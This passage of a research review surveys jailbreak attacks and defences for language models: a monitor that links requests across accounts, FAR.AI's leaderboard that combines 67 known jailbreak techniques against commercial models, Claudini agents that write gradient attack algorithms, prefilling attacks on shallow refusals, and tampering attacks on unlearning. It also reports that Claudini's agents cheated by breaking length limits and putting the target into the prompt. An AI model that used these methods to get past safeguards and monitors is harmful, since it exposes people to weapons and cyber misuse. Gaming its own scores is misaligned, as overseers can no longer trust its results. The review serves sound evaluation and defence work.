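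For example, if half of the 660,000 queries triggered a block and a company closed any account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. That is a serious obstacle unless the attacker can create accounts cheaply, so the monitor also has to connect activity across accounts.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor of this kind to catch cyberattacks that an attacker splits into innocent-looking tasks and spreads across many accounts. Attackers had already done something similar with Claude Code, and Anthropic uncovered the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions. When the researchers ran their own version of such an attack, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught it only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

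Their monitor converts each request into a list of numbers $e_t$ that represents its content, and compares this with the centers $c_j$ of groups of earlier requests:

$$j^*=\arg\max_j\,\langle e_t,c_j\rangle$$

The request joins the closest group $j^*$, or starts a new one if none is close enough. This is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. A standard monitor also scores each request for suspiciousness. When the sum of a group's highest scores exceeds a threshold, a language model reads the suspicious conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Several mildly suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review even if none would do so alone.

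In simulated traffic, this monitor caught distributed attacks about 30 percent earlier than standard monitoring and added almost no delay to 99 percent of requests. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which is a concern for services with millions of users. During two months of red teaming, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts. The search by Davies and colleagues also produces many variants of a few texts, so such a monitor might well detect it, but Brown and colleagues did not test this.

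*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that added up harmfulness scores over the turns of a single conversation. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor caught 12.1 percent of the successful attacks and raised false alarms on 15.1 percent of harmless conversations, so it was slightly more likely to flag a harmless conversation than a successful attack. The attackers had split their requests into polite questions that each scored low, so adding up the scores did not reveal the purpose.

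Monitoring also has to catch the attacker during the search for a jailbreak. A finished universal jailbreak takes few queries to use, and those may come from an account with no history of blocks. An attack developed on a stand-in is even harder to catch, because most of the search never reaches the company's servers. Developers therefore still need classifiers that are hard to beat with transferred attacks.

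### What developers have deployed since

UK AISI says that Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures specifically against Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Davies and colleagues summarize early experiments by Anthropic that suggest two measures besides probes. One is training classifiers on text that the attack produces, which may help them recognize new examples. The other is switching at random between two similar classifiers, which may help even if the attack can beat each one separately. Attackers overcame randomized defenses of image classifiers by averaging over many attempts, so switching may only make the search longer. That would still help defenders if longer searches are easier to detect.

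OpenAI has described broader changes, mostly aimed at cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, says that the safeguards for the earlier GPT-5.6 already included classifiers that read the model's internal activity. For Astra, OpenAI improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations. It also applies broader monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk, and the model refuses a wider range of their requests. A team is on call around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks. For biological misuse, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes automated monitoring backed by human reviewers, who can suspend accounts and in extreme cases notify the police.

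OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and its latest automated attacks. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure only the models' refusals. The two announcements give no detection rate for the monitoring across conversations, so they do not show whether it would catch a search of several hundred thousand queries spread over many accounts.

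## Reusing a library of known attacks: FAR.AI's leaderboard and AI agents that write attacks

Boundary Point Jailbreaking took months to develop, and each search needs hundreds of thousands of queries. Evaluators who want to test every new model need methods that take less time and fewer queries, and two projects from 2026 try to build them from existing attacks. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, combines known jailbreak techniques into new prompts and runs them on commercial models. In the Claudini project, AI agents combine known search algorithms, such as GCG, into new ones.

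### Mechanisms instead of prompts

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request itself, for example by presenting it as a gap to fill in a technical document. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a persona or an appeal to false authority. Seventeen change the request's form, for instance by encoding the text or turning it into an image. The last six are fixed follow-up messages sent after the model's first reply.

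A variant combines one core strategy with any number of additions, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up. Changes of form are limited to one because models often can't read a prompt with two. Even so, there are more than 100 million variants.

Timm and colleagues usually rewrote a technique instead of copying a published prompt. Companies patch prompts that circulate widely, so an exact copy will probably fail even if the mechanism behind it still works. For example, a model may have learned to refuse a famous role-play prompt but not the same request inside an unfamiliar story.

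This approach falls between direct and adapted transfer. The wording is new, but it isn't tailored to a particular safeguard, and the attack doesn't change in response to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out searches such as GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would cost too much.

### Testing 1,500 variants

A program drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly over the core strategies. An experienced red teamer put together another 500, also spread evenly, using combinations that tend to work.

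The researchers tested these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half state a harmful purpose, and the other half give no purpose but ask for technical details with little legitimate use. The requests without a stated purpose are a harder test because an attacker can't make them harmless by leaving out the bad intention.

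To save money, each variant was first tested on eight requests per area. Variants that succeeded on at least half of them were tested on 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tested on all 72. A variant counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75 percent of the requests in one area. The first screen loses few good attacks, since a variant that works exactly 75 percent of the time has about a 97 percent chance of passing it.

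Three automated judges scored each reply for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details. People labeled 600 replies to check the judges. The judges wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failed jailbreaks as successes but missed 23.6 percent of successful ones, so the counts of jailbreaks are probably too low. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

### Results for four models

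| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random variants | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | none found | 0 |

On Grok, 77 percent of the red teamer's variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46 and 1.8 percent. Both sets used the same 67 techniques, so the whole gain came from choosing which ones to combine.

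Because the techniques vary independently in the random variants, the researchers could measure how much a technique helps by comparing variants with and without it. The five techniques that the red teamer favored most, relative to random choice, all raised the success rate. Some techniques helped in every area on both weak models, while others helped in one area and lowered the success rate in another.

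Newer models were not always safer. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3. This fits earlier results from the UK AI Security Institute. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a model's general capability is only weakly correlated with its resistance to jailbreaks ($R^2=0.097$), and attributes the improvements in safeguards to engineering effort.

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two weak ones. A separate filter may be part of the reason. When Timm and colleagues sent Gemini the requests without a jailbreak, its service blocked almost all of the biological ones before the model wrote anything, and almost none of the others. But blocking plain requests isn't enough, since Grok's service blocked 39 percent of the plain chemical requests and its chemical safeguards still failed.

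The judges may also be part of the reason, because they missed a third of the real successes in biology. If those misses had been spread evenly across jailbreaks, one that worked every time would have scored about 67 percent, below the 75 percent bar. They can't have been spread that evenly, because the red teamer's variants produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the zeros for biology on Grok and Gemini are weaker evidence than they look.

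This problem probably affects the zeros for Claude and GPT much less. People who audited 200 replies from earlier Claude and GPT models found no real successes, so the judges had none to miss.

### What the dollar figures measure

The average costs in the table come from dividing the money spent on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and many of the 63 on Grok may be versions of the same trick. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend on finding a first jailbreak and confirming that it is reliable:

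$$\text{cost}\approx\text{price per attempt}\times\text{variants tried}\times\text{attempts per variant}$$

The estimate rises if the successful variants are near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten different tricks. Outside biology, the first jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 on Gemini. Where the search found nothing, the researchers give a lower bound of $14,200.

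FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares Grok's $58 with "more than $14,000" and calls the difference over a hundredfold, but the two figures were calculated differently. Applying the second method to both gives a gap of roughly 70-fold to 140-fold for Grok and 24-fold to 46-fold for Gemini. These gaps are still very large, and the models' ranking stayed the same under every change of settings that the researchers tried.

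The $14,200 bound mostly reflects the size of the test rather than the actual cost of breaking Claude Fable 5, because it grows in proportion to the number of variants that fail. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 variants without success, the bound would have been about ten times higher for the same model. All of the figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

### What zero successes in 1,000 can show

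Suppose that a share $p$ of all variants drawn in this way would be universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 random draws include none of them is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

If $p$ were 0.3 percent, this chance would be about 5 percent, so a share much above that would make the result surprising. Timm and colleagues use a slightly more cautious method, the 95 percent Wilson interval. With no successes in $n$ draws, its upper limit is

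$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}=\frac{3.84}{1003.84}\approx 0.4\%$$

Since 0.4 percent of 100 million variants is 400,000, the result is compatible with hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks built from these same 67 techniques. The upper limit for any single core strategy is much higher, at about 8 percent, because each strategy appeared in only about 43 random variants, none of which succeeded.

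The calculation doesn't apply to the red teamer's 500 variants, because they aren't a random sample. They may be the better evidence in practice, since more than three quarters worked on Grok and none worked on Claude or GPT.

Neither result sets an upper bound on how well adaptive attacks can do. The 0.4 percent figure applies to prompts drawn in one fixed way, which an adaptive attacker does not use. STACK, for example, broke a layered system on which three older attacks had failed.

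Direct evidence also shows that Claude Fable 5 could be broken shortly before FAR.AI tested it. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after addressing the problem, and FAR.AI ran its tests two weeks later. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concluded in mid-June that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Davies reported in December 2025 that his institute had broken every frontier system it tested, though some took seven hours to break, up from ten minutes six months earlier.

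### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy safeguards that stop every known or easily found version of these jailbreaks from working reliably in the five areas. Timm and colleagues treat failure as proof that a model falls short of the state of the art, since competing models already resist the same attacks. They don't consider a model secure just because it passes.

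This is a sensible way to use a static test, and AutoAttack has the same role for image classifiers. Both have the same weakness, which is that developers can tune their defenses to the test. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, so they may patch the variants that worked. But because there are so many possible variants, a later test can draw 1,000 new ones, and a developer who has fixed only the old ones should still fail.

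The leaderboard also does not measure how often the models refuse harmless requests. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain harmful request before the model answered, but a very strict filter that might also block harmless requests could do the same. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines a test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques with a measure of how well models still answer harmless questions.

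### Newer models

Other testers have used their own attacks on models released since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7 percent on Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. An attacker can try more than once, and if attempts were independent, 50 of them at 1.4 percent each would give about an even chance of at least one success. But many would fail for the same reason, so the true chance is probably lower.

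Rankings can also change within one release. In August 2026, the security company F5 (2026) placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of its own leaderboard and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, as FAR.AI did. A later version of the table, in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 High third.

### Claudini, agents that write search algorithms

In *Claudini*, an AI agent writes algorithms that search for jailbreaks, rather than writing the jailbreaks itself. It starts with the code and scores for more than 30 published methods, many of them based on GCG. In each round, the agent reads the results so far, writes a new algorithm and tests it with a fixed amount of compute. People step in only if it gets stuck or starts to cheat. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

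The agent tries to minimize the same kind of loss as GCG:

$$L(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_T$ is the exact output the attacker wants, and $x$ is the prompt, including the text that the search can change. The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to produce that output. The agent's algorithms use the gradient of this loss, so they are white-box attacks.

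One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open OpenAI model that reads a policy and a message and decides whether the message is safe. The goal was to make the model skip its reasoning and approve a harmful request. The agent developed its algorithms on a single request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best algorithms from two independent runs succeeded on 75 and 80 percent of these, compared with 47.5 percent for the best published method.

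Fooling this classifier is only part of a full attack, because the model behind it must still answer.

### From practice targets to MetaSecAlign

In a second run, the researchers gave the agent the artificial task of making a model output ten random tokens. The tokens have no meaning, so an algorithm can't score well by exploiting a model's habits, such as continuing an agreeable opening. The agent practiced on three open models in turn.

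The researchers then ran the agent's algorithms on MetaSecAlign, the model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The attack had to make the model print one fixed word in place of its answer to each of 50 instructions. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best algorithm succeeded all 50 times. The best published method succeeded 41 times, even after a standard tuning program had run 100 trials to improve its settings. This is direct transfer of a procedure, because the same algorithm ran a new search on the new model.

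The 100 percent success rate is not comparable with the 96 percent that Nasr and colleagues reached against MetaSecAlign. Their search had no access to the model's weights and had to make an agent carry out a malicious task, which is a more realistic test than making a model print a word.

The practice task also shows how unevenly the algorithms transferred. The table gives the loss for plain GCG, a tuned version of I-GCG (an improved GCG), and one of the two Claude algorithms that did best on average, all measured on random targets that the agent had not seen. A lower loss is better for the attacker.

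| Model | Used for practice | GCG | Tuned I-GCG | Claude's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | yes | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | yes | 5.04 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | no | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | no | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

On Llama 2, Claude's algorithm did worse than plain GCG, even though the agent had run 44 experiments on that model. On Gemma 2, a published method called ADC reached 0.27 without any tuning, much better than any algorithm Claude wrote. The gains on Llama 3 were much larger. MetaSecAlign builds on a Llama 3 model, so it may have been a favorable target for these algorithms.

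Tuning alone also greatly improved the older attacks, lowering plain GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. Evaluators who run published attacks with default settings will therefore tend to overestimate a defense's strength.

### How much the agents invented

The agents made most of their progress by combining existing methods. Claude's best algorithm for random targets started by combining two published methods, ADC and a way of rescaling gradients. Claude later merged the result with another variant of ADC, then adjusted the settings over 46 versions. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, independently arrived at the same basic idea and did about as well.

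The few newer ideas were ways to escape dead ends, such as changing some tokens at random when the search stops improving, and they made little difference. On random targets, the best version with an escape method reached a training loss of 0.37, compared with 0.12 for the merged and tuned algorithm. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the algorithm that scored 80 percent used an escape method and the one that scored 75 percent did not, but that is a difference of only two requests out of 40. The method it used, iterated local search, was already well known in other fields.

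Withholding the library had a much larger effect. When the researchers gave Claude only GCG to start from, its best loss on the practice task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. This was worse than the 1.70 the tuning program had reached just by adjusting a published method. Even then, Claude had more than GCG to work with, because it found another published method on the internet. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and ended at 6.03, compared with 1.06 with the library.

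The researchers suspect that their setup limited the agents, because an agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea. They regard the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. That is plausible, but they did not test a different setup.

The agents also cheated. After running out of real improvements against GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Claude exceeded the length limit, searched for lucky random seeds and started new runs from old solutions. This lowered its training loss but did not help on the held-out requests. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could put the random target into the starting prompt. This gave it the lowest loss of any agent, even on random targets it had not seen. The resulting algorithm's weakness showed only on MetaSecAlign, where it did worse than the best tuned published method.

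*Claudini* proposes that every new defense should, at a minimum, have to survive attacks of this kind. This is reasonable for open models, since the method is automatic and clearly stronger than GCG with default settings. But the agents could improve only the search, and people chose its goal. Much of the success against RMU and circuit breakers had come from choosing a different goal. That benefit doesn't show up in the practice task, where the attack by Geisler and colleagues, which had worked against circuit breakers by rewarding harmful replies, came close to last among the published methods because the researchers had removed the judge that made it effective. A defense could therefore survive Claudini's algorithms merely because they were optimizing for the wrong output.

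### Can agents break a defense they have not seen?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the harder task of working out an attack from the defense itself. It includes 75 defenses for image classifiers, 51 from real research code and 24 from a self-study course of published defenses rewritten as clean exercises. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and breaks a defense if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half of the original.

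The best agent on the real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defenses (21 percent) and 54 percent of the exercises. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the exercises but only 13 percent of the real defenses, so success on the tidy exercises was a poor predictor of success on research code.

Carlini and colleagues split the work into four steps, which shows where the agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the form an attack needs. It obtained gradients from 22, made a single gradient step work on 13 and completed a full PGD attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore happened before it attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks.

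Some of the later failures were closer to the real difficulty of adapting an attack. When a defense's gradients were no use for finding an attack, the agents never found a workaround like BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues had used. Giving an agent the paper that described a successful attack did not help much. Claudini's agents gained far more from earlier work, but they had working code instead of a paper, and they ran on models about a year newer. Either difference could explain the larger gain.

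*Claudini* still cites the scores from March 2025, which are probably far too low for current agents. Many of the failures were ordinary programming problems, and AI models have become much better programmers since then. AI coding assistants have also written successful attacks on Data Sentinel and MELON after reading the defenses' code. But a new run on the same 75 defenses would be hard to interpret, because newer models may have seen published attacks on several of them in training. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding new defenses as they appear, which would test whether an agent can adapt an attack to a defense without having already seen a successful attack on it.

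## What the cases share, and where transfer fails

Most of the attacks described so far are reworked versions of older ones. The table gives at least one example from each of the seven cases.

| Attack | Original target | New target | What changed | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Ordinary image classifiers | Thermometer encoding | A smooth substitute for the step that blocks the gradient | Weights | Accuracy fell to zero |
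| GCG | Refusal training | RMU unlearning | The goal, and the position of the added text | Weights to find the text, a chat window to use it | Accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 29.9 to 53.9% |
| GCG | Refusal training | Circuit breakers | The goal: harmful replies instead of an agreeing first line | Weights to find the text, a chat window to use it | Success rose from 2 to 50% |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Refusal training | Six protections for open models | The goal: general ability as well as harm | Weights | Harmful replies rose by 20 to 74 points |
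| General prompt search | No particular safeguard | Twelve published defenses | The goal, the feedback and the attacker's knowledge | Mostly inputs and outputs, with scores from filters | Over 90% success against most |
| Boundary Attack | Image classifiers | Classifiers guarding Claude and GPT-5 | A new way to detect small improvements | Only whether a query was blocked | Got past both |
| 67 known jailbreak techniques | Earlier chatbots | Four commercial models | Wording and combinations | Inputs and outputs | Many jailbreaks on two models, none on the other two |
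| Search algorithms written by AI agents | Practice task on open models | MetaSecAlign | Nothing (direct transfer) | Weights | 50 successes in 50 attempts |

The most common change was to the attack's goal. In five of the eight rows, the researchers needed a model's weights, at least while developing the attack. The table probably makes transfer look easier than it is, because researchers are more likely to publish attacks that worked. The only row with complete failures comes from FAR.AI's leaderboard, which runs the same attacks on every model and publishes the results whether or not the attacks work.

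### Abilities that are hidden but still present

These safeguards may fail in similar ways because many of them hide a dangerous ability without removing it. This explanation fits RMU well, since removing directions from the model's activations restored all the lost accuracy without teaching the model anything. It also fits refusal training and most protections against fine-tuning. By contrast, models that had never seen the hazardous texts because their training data was filtered withstood far more fine-tuning than models with circuit breakers.

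The explanation does not fit image classifiers, which have no hidden ability for an attack to recover. A classifier that labels a truck as an airplane has simply made a mistake. The explanation also does little to explain why a separate safeguard classifier misses a harmful request, since the model behind it can still answer. Prompt injection is different because an agent needs the ability to send emails, and the safeguard only has to control whose instructions the agent follows.

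### Protection that ends near the training conditions

A safeguard may also work only on inputs or attacks close to those in its training. Circuit breakers, trained on short exchanges, failed in long conversations. TAR withstood fine-tuning when the examples came in an order it had trained on, but failed when the order was different. Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures of defenses against fine-tuning to the same weakness, since none of these defenses rules out a harmful but still useful model further from the released weights.

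Thermometer encoding does not fit this pattern, because it failed on changes within the size limit its designers had set. Some protections also work well beyond the conditions they were trained on. SecPO's training used injections made for a small Llama model, yet it protected a Qwen model against a search attack not used in that training.

This explanation is hard to refute after the fact, because any successful attack differs from the training data in some way. It is more useful when it predicts a failure in advance, as it did for circuit breakers. Their resistance to a category of harm depended on how close that category was to their training data.

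### Refusals in the first few tokens

Refusal training seems to have a particularly narrow effect, concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with the same models before safety training. They fed both versions harmful answers to 330 requests and measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed at each position. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

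A little probability shows why this is a weakness. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $h$ a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest:

$$\pi_\theta(h\mid x)=\pi_\theta(h_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can bring the product close to zero by making only the first factor small. The second factor may stay near 1, and then an attacker who supplies the first token gets the rest of the answer. Llama 2's chat model produced harmful content 42.1 percent of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 percent of the time when they supplied the first 40.

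In the opposite experiment, the version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of requests, but to only 2.1 percent when its replies had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Much of refusal training's effect may therefore come from changing how replies begin.

This would explain why several attacks work on refusal training. GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model open its response by agreeing, prefilling supplies that opening directly, and repeated sampling relies on one appearing by chance. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first tokens of the response more than later ones. Six training steps on 100 examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

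Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by training Llama 2 on replies that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the same 330 requests.

| Attack | Original chat model | With deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

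The model's usefulness hardly changed. GCG still succeeded about half as often as before, so its success doesn't depend entirely on a weak opening. Fine-tuning on harmful data also still worked. Penalizing changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning largely blocked it, but this only helps when a company runs the fine-tuning itself, because someone who has downloaded the weights would leave the penalty out.

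These models are old, but newer work supports the same conclusion. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a training method that suppresses harmful text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, both at the start of the reply and deep into it. The resulting models also resist prefilling better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that even when a model is far into a harmful reply, its internal activity still carries a signal that the text is harmful. The signal is much clearer when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activity there.

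Deeper refusals are still not enough. Human testers broke DERTA on most requests, although it had learned to refuse partway through a harmful reply.

### Too narrow a view of the attacker

Some developers planned for an attacker with fewer options than a real one. MELON and Data Sentinel relied on the attacker not knowing about a hidden check. The system that STACK broke was strong against an attacker who had to beat every layer at once, but much weaker once the attacker could tell which layer had blocked a request. Developers of many fine-tuning defenses planned for an attacker who wants harmful output and doesn't care whether the model stays useful.

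This does not explain why the thirteen image defenses of 2020 failed. Most had faced adaptive attacks from their own designers, who had the right attacker in mind but carried out the attacks poorly. It also does not explain why SDD failed against the kind of fine-tuning its developers had used.

A narrow view of the attacker mainly explains why a developer missed a weakness, while the other two explanations concern the weakness itself. All three can apply to the same safeguard, as they did with RMU. It left the knowledge in the weights, its noise depended on the model recognizing certain words, and its developers tested it with a search designed to overcome refusals.

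### Shared representations

Similar models may also fail together because they process inputs in similar ways. A model's representation of a prompt is the pattern of internal activity that the prompt produces. Angell and colleagues measured how alike two models' representations are by finding each harmless prompt's 100 nearest neighbors in each model. If $G$ and $G'$ are the two resulting sets of neighbor pairs, the similarity is

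$$\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

which is 1 if the models agree on every neighbor and 0 if they agree on none.

Their imitation experiment used three pairs of models from different families. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two, and jailbreaks transferred better in all three. The researchers conclude that transferable jailbreaks exploit shared representations rather than isolated gaps in safety training.

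The experiment is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. But imitation training also changes a model in other ways. Transfer also did not rise exactly in step with similarity, which the researchers suggest is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

Fine-tuned copies of a model also seem to inherit its weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes a test that uses the original model's representations to predict whether a jailbreak will work on a fine-tuned version that wasn't used to develop the test. For models derived from Llama 2, the predictions were right at least about 75 percent of the time.

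Both studies concern transfer between models and keep the type of safeguard the same. There is a little evidence that attacks can also transfer between types of safeguard. The questions that Łucki and colleagues altered to get past RMU also raised the scores of the NPO and refusal-trained versions of the same model. If an attack changes how the shared base model represents a question, it may affect several safeguards that depend on that representation.

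Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers, arguing that stronger training of the model can't fix a flaw in its representations. But classifiers are usually language models too, and McKenzie and colleagues showed that jailbreaks can transfer between classifiers built from different open models.

Jailbreaks can also differ in how they act on a model. *HARC* (2026) measures two directions in a model's activity, one linked to recognizing harm and the other to refusing. A role-play prompt left the harm signal active but suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR, which rewrites the request, did the reverse. Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both signals. A safeguard that strengthens only one of them could therefore stop some attacks and miss others.

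### How well one attack predicts another

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether an evaluator can use some attacks to predict the success of others. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. They also included one TAR model released by its developers, for a total of 65 models.

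They ran eleven attacks on every model. Five used prompts: GCG, AutoPrompt (an older gradient search), BEAST (a search without gradients), a version of PAIR and a handwritten prompt. The other six were tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or internal activity. Two disturbed the activity, one at the embeddings and the other at a later layer. One pruned weights, and one fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text. The last two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one by changing all the weights and the other by training a small added set (LoRA).

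To compare the unlearning methods, they calculated a score:

$$\frac{\big[W(M)-W(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{W(M)-W(\text{random})}$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the unlearned one, $W$ is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and $U$ is the average score on three tests of general ability. A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on hazardous biology and has lost no general ability. The table shows the best version from each method, with accuracy in percent.

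| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient Difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
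| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

Circuit breakers, here trained to unlearn biology, had the best score, and prompt attacks barely worked on them, but tampering recovered most of the lost accuracy. TAR resisted tampering best, though its model often could not write fluently. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning on 64 biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The papers came from the set that unlearning was meant to preserve, so the gain is more evidence that the hazardous knowledge was still there.

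The prompt attacks' success rates were strongly correlated with each other across the 65 models, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.97. Correlations involving tampering attacks were generally weaker and more varied. Three common patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation in all eleven sets of results. The researchers take this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

However, the 65 models are closely related. All come from Llama 3 8B, and 64 were saved at successive stages of only eight training runs. Some of the correlation may arise simply because all attacks become harder as unlearning proceeds. The researchers also left out two attacks, translation and prompts containing many examples, because both consistently failed.

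Fine-tuning gave a fairly reliable upper estimate of what prompts could achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. A stricter test used a prompt attack from UK AISI that the researchers defending the models had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models, although the correlations were weaker. When UK AISI tested the models on its own biology questions instead of WMDP, most tampering results did little to predict the outcome.

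Adding tampering attacks also improved predictions of the worst result from any prompt attack. With four attacks as predictors, the fit rose from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Adding them did not consistently improve predictions of the average result, which other prompt attacks already predicted well.

The upper estimate did not hold in every setting. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning beat the five prompt attacks on all eight refusal-trained models, but it did not generally beat Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack. The two attacks' success rates were still correlated, so fine-tuning gave some indication of which models were weaker, though nine models are too few for a firm conclusion.

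Testing with fine-tuning can also underestimate the danger if a developer designed the safeguard specifically to resist fine-tuning, as with SEAM. An evaluator who treats the result as the worst case should therefore try at least one other kind of tampering.

### When two layers miss the same attacks

The Swiss-cheese argument for layered safeguards depends on the layers missing different attacks. If two layers each miss 10 percent of attacks and fail independently, 1 percent of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10 percent get through and the second layer adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends this to ten layers that each fail 10 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10 percent if they always fail together.

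Real layers fall between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that check the same input:

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. If both miss rates are 10 percent, the result is 1 percent plus $\rho$ times 9 percent, so 5.5 percent of attacks get through when $\rho$ is 0.5.

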